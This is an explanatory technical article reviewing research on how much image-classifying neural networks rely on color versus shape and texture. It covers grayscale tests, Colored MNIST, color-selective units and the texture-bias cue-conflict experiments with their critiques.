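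The study lists the classes sunglass, tank suit, ladle, coffeepot, chain and tam-tam (a kind of gong) as unusually dependent on color. This is odd because, apart from the gong, these objects have no obvious typical color, and the list includes none of the foods and reddish dogs that VGG16 failed to recognize after Wagner and colleagues swapped the color channels. One reason may be that a gray orange does not have the color of something else, so a network can still recognize it by its shape and peel. The list may also contain some noise, since ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class. "Sunglass" also competes with a separate class, "sunglasses", so almost any change to the image could switch the network's answer from one to the other.

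Converting images to grayscale tests whether a network can classify them without color. Burgert and colleagues also tested whether networks can classify images by color alone, combining Patch Shuffle with the bilateral filter to remove shape and texture. The networks, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on several photograph datasets, lost almost all their accuracy. Accuracy was higher with only texture left in the images and highest with only shape.

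Color alone is therefore far from enough to classify these photographs, though it could still matter when other cues are present. For example, a network might use shape to narrow an animal down to two breeds and then use color to choose between them. Such a network would fail with color alone, but it would also confuse some of those breeds in grayscale images. Patch Shuffle also moves colors around, so the network loses information about their positions, such as blue above and green below. The remaining color information is closer to a list of the colors in the picture than to what the original contained.

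### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

The same method works for images without a recognizable object, where the results for color are quite different. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five datasets from each of three fields. In the main results, networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on everyday photographs lost little accuracy when the images were turned gray. The medical networks, trained from scratch, lost a substantial part of their accuracy on most datasets. The exception was ChestMNIST, whose X-rays are already gray. Removing color can't lower accuracy on this dataset, so including it in the medical average makes color look less important than it is for the other four.

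Networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture than those in the other two fields, which makes sense for classes such as farmland and residential areas. Their performance also dropped notably on grayscale images. Burgert and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that colors correlate strongly with types of land cover.

Some of the difference between fields comes from training. When Burgert and colleagues pretrained the satellite networks on ImageNet too, the damage from removing texture or color fell by up to 20%. Networks for everyday photographs were more sensitive to color when trained from scratch. But the patterns in medical and satellite images stayed broadly the same after pretraining.

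Channel Shuffle gave results similar to grayscale on nearly all the datasets, but it reduced performance more on DermaMNIST, a set of skin lesion photographs. Doctors use color to judge such lesions, so a large drop there does not necessarily mean that the networks rely too much on color.

### An easy set of pictures

The figure of 0.924 for ResNet-50 probably understates the importance of color because of how Burgert and colleagues chose the images. For each category, they took the photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and added others by hand for airplane, knife and oven, where there were too few. If a network scores "boat" ten points above any other class and color contributes three of those points, removing color reduces the lead to seven and the answer stays the same. On a harder picture with a lead of two points, losing three would change the answer.

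This selection affected accuracy on the original images. ResNet-50 with basic training got 95.4% of them right, more than any of the other 11 networks, although its accuracy on ImageNet as a whole is only 74%, compared with about 83 to 84% for ConvNeXtV2.

The broad categories also hide errors. If a network mistakes a redbone for a Rhodesian ridgeback in a gray photograph, the answer still counts as correct because both are dogs. Suppose a network names the right breed in 80 of 100 color photographs of dogs and in 60 of the same photographs in gray, but always names some breed of dog. It would keep 0.75 of its accuracy when scored by breed but show no loss when scored by category.

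Results for all 1,000 classes suggest that these two choices matter. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, tested an ordinary ResNet-34 on the whole ImageNet validation set. Its accuracy fell from 73.9% in color to 62.4% in gray, a relative accuracy of 0.84. The ResNet that De and Pedersen tested had a relative accuracy of 0.86 with saturation set to 0. These losses of 14% to 16% are about twice the 7.6% that ResNet-50 lost on the 16 categories. The comparison is inexact because the networks differ, but suppressing texture shows a similar contrast within a single architecture. ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy to the bilateral filter on the 16 categories and an average of 38% across the 1,000 classes.

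The 0.84 figure measures only the effect of removing color, not of making it wrong. Kihara and colleagues also rotated the hue of the images, and the accuracy of the same ResNet-34 dropped sharply at some angles.

### Matching the damage across cues

Burgert and colleagues' transformations do not suppress each cue equally, which makes the cues hard to compare. By their validation scores, the bilateral filter left about half of the texture, while Patch Shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. If a network loses more accuracy from the shuffle, it may depend more on shape, or the shuffle may have removed more of what anyone would need to recognize the object.

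Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to separate these explanations. They measure how much a transformation blurs the differences between categories, without using any of the networks under test. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Divide each image into regions of several sizes and use a fixed mathematical filter (a wavelet transform) to measure the detail in each region, separately for red, green and blue.
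2. Use the unaltered images to find the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories, which gives each image a position in a space of at most 15 dimensions.
3. Compute J, the spread between the category averages divided by the spread of images within each category.
4. Transform the images, place them in the same space, and compute J again.

The Semantic Degradation Index is then

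SDI = 1 − J_suppressed / J_clean

If J falls from 2 to 1.5, SDI is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of a Gaussian blur, which weakens texture, and of a grid distortion, which disrupts shape by bending the image smoothly rather than cutting it into squares. They compared the accuracy of five convolutional networks at equal SDI. All five lost more accuracy from the blur than from the distortion, the opposite of the ranking Burgert and colleagues found.

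Calibration may not be the only reason for the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced Patch Shuffle. In a pilot test at fixed strengths, before any matching, four of their five convolutional networks already lost more from the blur than from the distortion. A weakness of SDI is that it uses up to 512 components to separate only 800 images and then computes J_clean on those same images, so some of the separation may be accidental and easily disturbed by any change. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the transformations, networks, images and measurements they used.

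Jiang and colleagues did not calibrate color. They tested grayscale only in the pilot, as a single condition without an SDI value, and their matched comparison covers shape and texture. The pilot repeats the earlier result that grayscale reduces accuracy less than the other changes, for all ten networks tested. But the size of the reduction differs between the studies, even though Jiang and colleagues followed the same plan for choosing images. ResNet-50 kept 87.6% of its accuracy on grayscale images, compared with 92.4% for Burgert and colleagues' version with basic training, and ConvNeXt kept 89.8%, compared with 96.1%. A difference of a few points between two networks in either study is therefore weak evidence that one design relies more on color.

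The lack of calibration affects some conclusions about color more than others. Grayscale removes all hue and saturation, so weak suppression can't explain why ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy on those images. It is harder to tell whether the network uses color more or less than the images warrant. If color carried little information about the 16 categories, even a network that made full use of it would lose little accuracy in grayscale. SDI could help, since it uses measurements from all three color channels. An experimenter could fade the colors gradually and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from a slight blur at the same SDI.

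### Why the 2020 losses were larger

Correcting for chance puts Singh and colleagues' results on the scale that Burgert and colleagues used to compare datasets. The last two columns of this table give the relative accuracy on grayscale images of their ResNet-18, trained from scratch or pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned without color jitter.

| Dataset | Classes | Image width (pixels) | Training images per class | From scratch | Pretrained |
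|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 10 | 96 | 500 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pets | 37 | 224 | 99 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 64 | 500 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| CUB-200 birds | 200 | 224 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Flowers | 102 | 224 | 60 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

The correction changes little. For the networks trained from scratch, it makes the largest difference on STL-10, where the plain ratio is 0.91, so the formula does not explain why the two studies disagree.

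The two studies nearly agree on similar tasks. STL-10, which has ten easily distinguished classes, is the closest match to the 16 categories. On grayscale images, ResNet-18 kept 0.90 of its accuracy on STL-10, and ResNet-50 with basic training kept 0.92 on the 16 categories. The heavy dependence on color that Singh and colleagues reported comes from their other datasets, especially the birds and flowers.

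Pretraining explains much of the remaining difference. On Flowers, it raised relative accuracy from 0.17 to 0.66, so comparing Singh and colleagues' networks trained from scratch with Burgert and colleagues' pretrained ones exaggerates the conflict. Both groups found that networks trained from scratch are more sensitive to the loss of color. Burgert and colleagues' flower network trained from scratch also kept a fairly high share of its accuracy when they shuffled the image heavily, which suggests that it used color or texture more than shape.

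Pretraining does not fully explain why the two studies differ. Burgert and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy on gray images as minor for their pretrained networks, and their datasets include both Flowers and Pets. Singh and colleagues, however, found a relative accuracy of 0.66 on Flowers, which is not a minor loss. They used a smaller network and fine-tuned it at a learning rate of 0.01, while Burgert and colleagues used 0.00001 and a different training algorithm. The smaller steps may have left Burgert and colleagues' network closer to its ImageNet weights, and so less adapted to the colors of particular flowers. Neither group varied the learning rate to test this.

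The two groups probably also divided the flower photographs differently. The standard division has 1,020 images for training, 1,020 for validation and 6,149 for testing. Singh and colleagues trained on 6,149 and tested on 2,040, which appears to be the standard division in reverse. Their network reached 92.0% when trained from scratch, while Burgert and colleagues' reached 51.9%, roughly the gap one might expect if the second network had a much smaller training set. The effect on color reliance is unclear, because extra photographs could help a network learn either the typical colors of each species or the shapes of its petals.

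The number of classes could not fully explain the differences among Singh and colleagues' own datasets, and a comparison with ImageNet is further evidence against that explanation. Tiny ImageNet consists of small pictures from 200 ImageNet classes, and the pretrained ResNet-18 kept only 0.51 of its accuracy when they were converted to gray. Kihara and colleagues' ResNet-34 kept 0.84 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes at full size. If more classes always meant more dependence on color, the ResNet-34 should have lost the larger share of its accuracy. Shrinking a picture to 64 by 64 pixels removes fine texture and small parts but leaves large areas of color, so a network trained on such pictures may depend more on color. Differences in network size and the amount of training data may also contribute.

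Singh and colleagues used bird images at 224 pixels, so small image size can't explain their result for birds. Even after pretraining, ResNet-18 kept only 0.40 of its accuracy on grayscale bird images, the lowest figure for any of the pretrained networks. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for everyday photographs lose little without color, but they did not test a bird dataset. Their finding therefore doesn't cover bird classification, where Singh and colleagues' pretrained networks depended most on color.

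## How networks come to use color: colored digits and color-selective units

Singh and colleagues could only suggest reasons why color reliance differed so much between their datasets, because nobody controls how closely color correlates with the label in photo datasets. With artificial images, an experimenter can set this correlation exactly and then check whether a network learns it.

### Digits whose color predicts the label

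MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 small grayscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned it into a two-class task called Colored MNIST. They made each image in four steps:

1. Assign a provisional label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label, which the network has to predict.
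3. Copy the final label as a color code, and flip the code with probability p.
4. Color the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

They set p to 0.2 in one training set, 0.1 in a second training set of the same size, and 0.9 in the test set. Predicting 1 for red and 0 for green is therefore correct 80% of the time on the first training set and 90% on the second, an average of 85%, but only 10% on the test set. Identifying every digit perfectly and ignoring color gives 75% accuracy on all three sets, because step 2 makes a quarter of the labels disagree with the digit.

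On the training images, the most accurate rule is to follow color every time, and adding shape does not improve it. The flips are independent, so the log odds from the two cues add. Color contributes ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73 and shape contributes ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10, so color outweighs shape whenever they disagree.

| Rule or training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Color only (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
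| Shape only (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Ordinary training on gray digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |

Ordinary training produced a network that did much worse than guessing on the test set. Its training accuracy is above 85%, the most that any general rule can reach, so it must also have memorized some individual images. It could score 17.1% instead of 10% by going against the color on somewhat fewer than one test image in ten. The network trained on gray digits came within two points of the 75% limit, so shape was learnable.

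Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization, a training method that adds a penalty when the best final classifier for the network's internal features differs between the two training sets. Relying on color incurs this penalty because color matches the label 80% of the time in one set and 90% in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both. The method removed most of the dependence on color, but *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that it fails in variants of the task, most clearly when color is the stable cue and the digit is the unreliable one.

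Colored MNIST is often cited in discussions of color bias, but it is limited evidence about convolutional networks. The experiment used a small fully connected network, in which every first-layer unit receives all 2 × 14 × 14 input values. Color was also a better predictor than shape in training, so any good learner would have used it. The experiment therefore can't show whether networks favor color when shape predicts the label equally well.

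### When color and shape predict the label equally well

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested that case with convolutional networks. Each image in their Trifeature dataset shows one of ten shapes, filled with one of ten textures, in one of ten colors. They made 100 versions of every combination, rotating the shape and placing it at a random position, for a total of 100,000 images. By choosing which images to include, they could control how often any two of the three features occurred together.

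To find out what a network represents, they froze its weights and trained a decoder, a single linear layer that predicts color, shape or texture from the activity in one of the network's later layers. They first did this with untrained networks with random weights. Color was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. The decoder predicted color perfectly in both AlexNet and ResNet-50.

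They then trained networks on images in which shape and color both predicted the label perfectly. After training, color was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet, and shape much less so. In two of the layers, shape was harder to decode than before training. When shape and texture were the two perfect predictors, shape was easier to decode than texture. ResNet-50 showed the same order of color, then shape, then texture, as did untrained networks.

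The way networks learn suggests an explanation. For a two-class task with the usual loss function, the size of every weight change is proportional to the error p − y, where y is the correct label (0 or 1) and p is the probability that the network assigns to class 1. Before training, p is about 0.5, so the error on each image is about 0.5 in size. If color is already easy to read from the untrained network's random features, adjusting the last layer is enough to bring p to 0.99 for images of class 1, which shrinks the error to 0.01. Detecting shape requires coordinated changes in earlier layers, and by then little error is left to drive them. Hermann and Lampinen's results fit this account, although the two researchers tested the order of preference and not each step of the mechanism.

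A network can also rely more on an easier cue when that cue is less reliable. Hermann and Lampinen showed this with strings of 32 binary digits instead of images. One half of each string held a cue that a single linear layer can extract, and the other half held a cue that requires a nonlinear combination of inputs. When the easy cue matched the label 80% of the time and the harder cue 90%, a five-layer fully connected network relied more on the easy cue. They trained on only 256 examples, so a larger training set might have changed the result.

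*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how well it predicts the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In the paper's theoretical analysis, a bias toward available cues is inevitable in a nonlinear network with one hidden layer but does not arise in a linear one.

Associating color with the label did not always make color more decodable, however. In another set of Trifeature experiments, one feature predicted the label perfectly and a second matched it only some of the time. Training generally left the second feature as decodable as before or less so, and made it slightly more decodable only when the match rate reached 90%. A moderately predictive color cue may therefore add little when shape predicts the label perfectly.

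These image experiments are only indirect evidence of color bias. They measure what information a decoder can extract from inside the network, but they don't test whether the network's answers depend on color or shape when the two disagree.

### Digits whose color carries no information

A network can also fail on recolored digits without having learned that color predicts the label. Elavarthi, Lee and Ralescu (2023), in *On the Ability of CNNs to Extract Color-Invariant Intensity-Based Features*, made three versions of MNIST in which every digit class has the same mix of colors. The first contains only green digits. In the second, each digit is a single color, randomly red, green or blue. In the third, each digit has three horizontal bands, one of each color in random order. They made the same three versions of FashionMNIST, which contains grayscale pictures of clothes and shoes, and trained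 a small convolutional network on each version.

| Training images | Tested on green | Tested on one random color | Tested on three bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, green | 99% | 40% | 21% |
| Digits, one random color | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Digits, three bands | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Clothes, green | 91% | 49% | 25% |
| Clothes, one random color | 91% | 90% | 85% |
| Clothes, three bands | 91% | 90% | 91% |

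The 40% accuracy for the network trained on green digits overstates how well it handled other colors. A third of the test images were green, and at 99% accuracy they account for 33 of the 40 points. The remaining 7 points come from the red and blue images, which make up two thirds of the set, so the network got only about 10% of them right, the chance level for ten classes. The same calculation for clothes gives about 28%.

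Elavarthi and colleagues conclude that the network did not learn features that are independent of color. The cause is probably simpler than a color bias. In a pure green image, the red and blue channels are 0 everywhere. Training changes each first-layer weight in proportion to the pixel value it multiplies, so the weights for red and blue receive no training signal and stay essentially random. The network then has to process a red digit with these untrained weights. This makes it extremely sensitive to color, even though it has not associated any color with any digit.

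Changing the design of the network helped somewhat. Elavarthi and colleagues had used batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activity using statistics from many images. With layer normalization, which rescales it separately for each image, accuracy rose from 40% to 56% on digits of one random color and from 21% to 47% on digits with bands. Three standard architectures, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50, scored between 39% and 49% on digits of one random color. Varying the training colors helped far more. A network trained on each color separately scored 97% on digits with all three, a combination absent from its training images.

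### From artificial images to photographs

Colored MNIST establishes that a network can learn color as a shortcut, and Trifeature that convolutional networks can represent color at the expense of an equally useful shape. Neither result measures how much a network trained on ImageNet relies on color. Arjovsky and colleagues made color agree with the label 80% or 90% of the time in a two-class task, and they corrupted a quarter of the labels so that shape could predict them with at most 75% accuracy. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so most colors occur in many of them, and the shape of an object such as a bus predicts its label much more reliably than shape does in Colored MNIST. Color is also unusually easy to extract from artificial images. A single pixel of a red digit is enough to determine its color, while a photographed object has shadows, highlights and several colors, and its background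 has colors of its own.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* reports that common vision networks trained on more natural images rely on incidental features more than the statistics of the data justify. This finding covers incidental features in general, with no figure for color. Another approach is to look inside networks already trained on photographs.

### Color-selective units

A unit is a single element of a layer, such as one filter applied at one position. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (2017), Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues measured how strongly each unit in a network responds to particular colors. They used VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they collected the image patches that activated it most, up to 100, and averaged them, giving more weight to patches that activated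 it more strongly. They call the result the neuron feature. If a unit responds to red mushrooms, its neuron feature looks like a blurred red mushroom. If it responds to a shape in any color, the different colors average out to gray.

The color selectivity index describes how far the colors in this average picture depart from shades of gray:

index = (1/90) · arccos( b·v / (|b| |v|) )

Here b is the direction from black to white in a color space, v is the direction in which the colors of the neuron feature vary most, and arccos gives the angle between them in degrees. The index is 0 if the neuron feature varies only in brightness and 1 if it varies only in color. An angle of 45 degrees gives 0.5.

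By this measure, 40% of the units in the first layer and 30% in the second were color-selective, as were around 20% in the deeper layers. In a preliminary experiment, Rafegas and colleagues also tested VGG-M on a subset of ImageNet in color and in gray. Its first answer was wrong for 27.5% of the images in color and 51.1% in gray. The right class was missing from its top five answers for 10.1% of the images in color and 26.4% in gray. They conclude that the belief that color is dispensable has no basis.

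VGG-M therefore kept 67% of its accuracy, a share between those of AlexNet and VGG19 in De and Pedersen's test without saturation.

A weakness of the index is that it describes the colors of the patches that activate a unit, whether or not the unit's response depends on those colors. Suppose a unit responds to the texture of leaves. Nearly all the patches that activate it most strongly will be green, and so will its neuron feature, even if the unit would respond just as strongly to a gray leaf.

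A different index, which Rafegas and Vanrell also proposed, avoids this problem. Sanchez-Cesteros, Rincon and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures*, describe it as

CSI = 1 − Σ w′ / Σ w

where w is the unit's activation by one of its best patches, w′ is its activation by the same patch in gray, and the sums run over all those patches. The leaf unit would score 0. A unit that loses 60% of its activation in gray would score 0.6. Both measures go by the name "color selectivity index", so percentages from different papers may not be comparable.

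A researcher can measure how color-selective a first-layer filter is by inspecting its weights, without using any images. *A Kernel-Aware Regularization Model for Chromatic-Robust Detection* (2026) splits each filter's weights into a part that is equal across red, green and blue and a part that differs between them. The filter's score is the second part's share of the total. A filter with identical weights in all three channels scores 0, and one that subtracts green from red scores 1. The method doesn't work for deeper layers because their inputs are no longer red, green and blue channels.

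### How color sensitivity changes with depth

In *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk (2017) compared VGG-19's responses to color and gray images. They took each unit's average activation over a set of color photographs and subtracted its average over gray versions of the same photographs. They called a unit color-sensitive if the difference, in either direction, was more than twice the standard deviation for its layer. About 7.1% of the units in every layer met this condition.

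The cutoff largely determines this figure, so it doesn't contradict the 20% to 40% in VGG-M. If the differences in a layer followed a bell curve centered on zero, about 5% of units would exceed two standard deviations however sensitive the layer was overall. The averages can also obscure units that respond to color. If red raises a unit's activity and green lowers it by the same amount, a mixed set of photographs may leave the average unchanged.

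Engilberge and colleagues' average sensitivity per layer is more informative than the count. It fell with depth, while units became more specific to particular classes, which agrees with the trend in VGG-M. However, *Color for object recognition*, a study of three networks by Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), found high color sensitivity in the last convolutional layer. Units in early layers preferred a broad range of hues, while those in late layers mostly preferred hues along an axis from blue to orange.

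Training on photographs seems to strengthen the representation of color. *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks* found that networks trained for object recognition separated different colors of the same object more than random networks did. But in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, training a network to classify shape made color harder to decode when color was unrelated to the label. The studies used different measures, but the results probably differ because color helps to identify objects in photographs.

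Architecture also affects how a network encodes color. In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) trained 2,490 networks, varying their depth and the width of an early layer. When the network was deep and this layer was very narrow, the layer learned a simple code in which units respond to one color channel and are inhibited by another. Shallower networks without a narrow layer learned a more complex, nonlinear code.

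### What color-selective units contribute to the answer

Engilberge and colleagues showed VGG-19 uniformly colored images covering the whole color wheel and found a unit in the last convolutional layer that responded to yellow. The photographs that activated it most were all of yellow buses. This finding may help explain why VGG16, a close relative, failed on more than nine in ten school buses after Wagner and colleagues swapped their color channels. A unit that requires both the color and the object would stop responding to such a bus. The link is only suggestive, since nobody has shown that VGG16 has the same unit or that its answers depend on it.

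Flachot and Gegenfurtner found that when they changed the colors of images, networks were more likely to misclassify images that had activated color-sensitive units. Accuracy was highest for the colors these units responded to most.

Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues ran a stricter test by switching units off in VGG16, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, which they had trained on four small datasets. They sorted the filters at the end of the last block into four bands by CSI, disabled one band at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. Losses tended to be larger for the more color-selective bands. On Tiny ImageNet, DenseNet-121 lost 16% when they disabled the most selective filters. But the largest loss in any of the standard networks, 21%, came from disabling a band of moderately low selectivity in VGG16. ResNet-50 never lost more than 2%, so its remaining filters could apparently make up for the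 disabled ones.

The amount of a network's activity that reflects color is also a poor guide to how much the network relies on color. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report an object's color, shape and texture together, so that each feature mattered equally for the task. They measured how much of the variation in the networks' activity each feature explained. Color explained the most in plain convolutional networks, but shape explained the most in ResNets, which have connections that skip layers. Both kinds of network had learned color fastest and shape slowest. When the images had three objects and the answers were simpler, color and texture explained more than shape in both. A large share of color-related activity can therefore reflect the architecture or the task, and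 measuring how much a network relies on color requires testing it on recolored images.

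## From the texture-bias experiment to a color-bias experiment

When a network misclassifies a recolored image, the error counts as color bias only if the network picks the class that the new color suggests. Channel swaps seldom allow this check because the new color, such as magenta on a bus, is usually not typical of any obvious class. Cue-conflict images make the check possible because each cue comes from a known class. The best-known experiment with such images set texture, rather than color, against shape.

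### How the texture-bias experiment worked

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues started with 160 color photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and airplane. They added 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The animal textures are patches of skin or fur. A bottle has no such surface, so its texture picture shows many bottles side by side. Geirhos and colleagues kept only pictures that four ImageNet-trained networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) all classified correctly.

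They then combined object photographs with texture pictures by style transfer. The algorithm adjusts an image's pixels until a trained network's activity at each position resembles its activity for the object photograph, which preserves the layout. At the same time, it makes the correlations between units, pooled over all positions, resemble those for the texture picture. Pooling discards the location of each detail, so the texture spreads over the whole image.

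Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 256 combinations of a shape category and a texture category, or 1,280 in all. They excluded 80 images from the analysis because the shape and texture belong to the same category and so don't conflict.

Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same images, with their 1,000 ImageNet classes mapped to the 16 categories. The measure is

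shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape and N_texture count the answers that match each cue. Answers that match neither drop out.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 assigned "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% for an image of a tabby cat with elephant skin, and its next two predictions were a lemur and a black swan.

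Geirhos and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they told another ten people to ignore shape and click on the texture category, but the answers still showed a substantial shape bias. In the second, they made conflict images without style transfer, by cutting the outline of one object out of a texture picture of another. People again favored shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker, so the size of the bias depends on how the experimenter makes the images.

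### Training on stylized images

To test whether a network could learn to use shape instead, Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting and kept its original label, so the surface of an object no longer predicted its class. A ResNet-50 trained on this Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the original images. Both networks had the same architecture, so the training images account for the difference.

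However, the network trained only on stylized images was less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, scoring 60.2% compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both collections and then fine-tuning on photographs gave 76.7%.

Style transfer from a painting also transfers the painting's colors, so color in Stylized-ImageNet predicts the class about as poorly as texture does. The rise in shape bias may therefore come partly from networks learning to ignore color, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of learning to ignore texture.

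Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that less drastic changes to the training images have a large effect too. Standard training uses random crops of each photograph, some covering as little as 8% of it. A small crop can cut off an object's outline but leaves its surface visible. When they trained ResNet-50 on central crops instead, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. Small crops preserve an object's color as well as its texture, so they may also encourage color bias, though Hermann and colleagues did not measure this.

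They then changed the appearance of half the training images, adding one kind of change at a time. The table gives percentages for ResNet-50, and each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 11.7 | 48.4 | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| + color distortion | 15.3 | 44.2 | 25.8 | 76.9 |
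| + blur | 17.2 | 38.8 | 30.7 | 76.8 |
| + noise | 20.1 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| + crops of at least 64% | 29.1 | 30.7 | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| + changes to three quarters of images | 33.3 | 27.1 | 55.2 | 72.0 |
| + three times as much training | 38.3 | 23.3 | 62.2 | 71.1 |

The blur row may contain an error, because its first three figures are identical to those Hermann and colleagues report elsewhere for noise alone.

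Color distortion leaves the pattern of an object's surface largely intact, yet it raised shape bias by 6 points without reducing accuracy. One explanation is that some of the answers counted as "texture" were based on color. Another is that varied colors make training harder in a way that encourages the use of shape. Testing the networks trained with and without color distortion on gray versions of the conflict images would help to decide between these explanations, since the gap in shape bias should shrink if the first is correct.

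### What the texture images contain besides texture

In suppression experiments, Burgert and colleagues found that networks depend more on local shape than on texture. They also point out that the texture cue in the conflict images carries color and pieces of shape. The cat with elephant skin, for example, is gray as well as wrinkled. An image with the texture of "bottle" can contain recognizable bottles, so a network that classifies it as "bottle" may have used their shape.

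They also object that the texture covers the background, whereas the shape occupies only part of the picture. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) tests this objection directly with ResNet-50. Removing the texture outside the object raised shape bias from 21.4% to 66.3%. The share of images classified by shape rose from about 14% to 44%, while the share classified by texture fell from 52% to 22%. The total stayed at about 66%, so the network was switching from one cue to the other. The mask also makes the outline clearer, so the experiment strengthens the shape cue as well as weakening the texture cue.

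In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), masking the background raised shape bias in ordinary networks about as much as training on stylized images did.

Another way to avoid the problem is to put the texture only on the object from the start. *3DB* (2021) describes images rendered from eight three-dimensional models, each covered in turn with seven animal skins. Accuracy on images that the network had originally classified correctly fell by 90% to 95%, so background texture can't fully explain the networks' errors. But the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the network named the animal, and the skins also changed the objects' colors.

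Burgert and colleagues' remaining objection is that the human participants responded by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have led them to match shapes when they were unsure. Participants told to go by texture used the same kind of response screen, so their persistent shape bias does not rule this out.

### Problems with the ratio

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, question the images and the calculation. They asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in samples of the conflict images and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Many of the textures are hard for people to recognize. In other images the texture overwhelms the shape, as with a keyboard hidden by an elephant-skin texture. If one cue is barely visible, a preference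 for the other reveals little about the classifier.

The ratio also doesn't show how often a network uses either cue. Kim and colleagues compare a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right with another that gets 80% and 20% right. Both have a shape bias of 80%. Shape bias can even rise because a network gets worse. When they tested ResNets stored at progressively lower numerical precision, accuracy fell while shape bias on the conflict images rose. On Kim and colleagues' own test images, the networks became less able to use either shape or texture.

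Restricting the answers to a few categories causes a further distortion. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second for an image with a cat's shape, but "rabbit" is not on the list, its answer becomes "cat", and the experimenter counts a shape response that the network would not otherwise have given. Across the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested, accuracy on the conflict images averaged 20% for shape and 30% for texture with restricted answers, but 4% and 21% with all labels allowed. Dividing the average shape accuracy by the sum of the two averages gives a shape bias of 40% with restricted answers and 16% with all labels allowed, for the same networks and images.

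There is still a reason to restrict networks' answers when comparing them with people, who also choose from 16 categories. Kihara and colleagues used the 16-category version to compare nine ResNet-34 networks with people in September 2026, six months after Kim and colleagues' critique.

### Pure cues and ranks

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. It has ten categories that people recognize mainly by shape, such as clock and hourglass, and ten that they recognize mainly by texture, such as brain coral and strawberry. Kim and colleagues used 300 source images per category to make images that isolate either shape or texture, and people inspected every resulting image. Agreement between viewers rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

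The new measure uses the rank of the correct class among all the labels a network knows. For N test images,

shape sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1 / (rank of the correct shape class)

and texture sensitivity has the same form. A correct first choice contributes 1, a second place 0.5 and a hundredth place 0.01. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. Reporting the sensitivities next to the preference separates a network that uses both cues well from one that can use neither.

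By this measure, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the style-transfer images, so it no longer appears to favor texture.

The replacement test, though, uses images that isolate the cues, so it measures how well a network can use each one alone. A network that can use both might still follow texture whenever the two conflict. Kim and colleagues support their test partly by showing that it gives the results they expected for different training methods. For example, they expected adversarial training to leave cue preference unchanged, and it did on their images but not on the style-transfer ones. This supports the new test only if their expectation was right.

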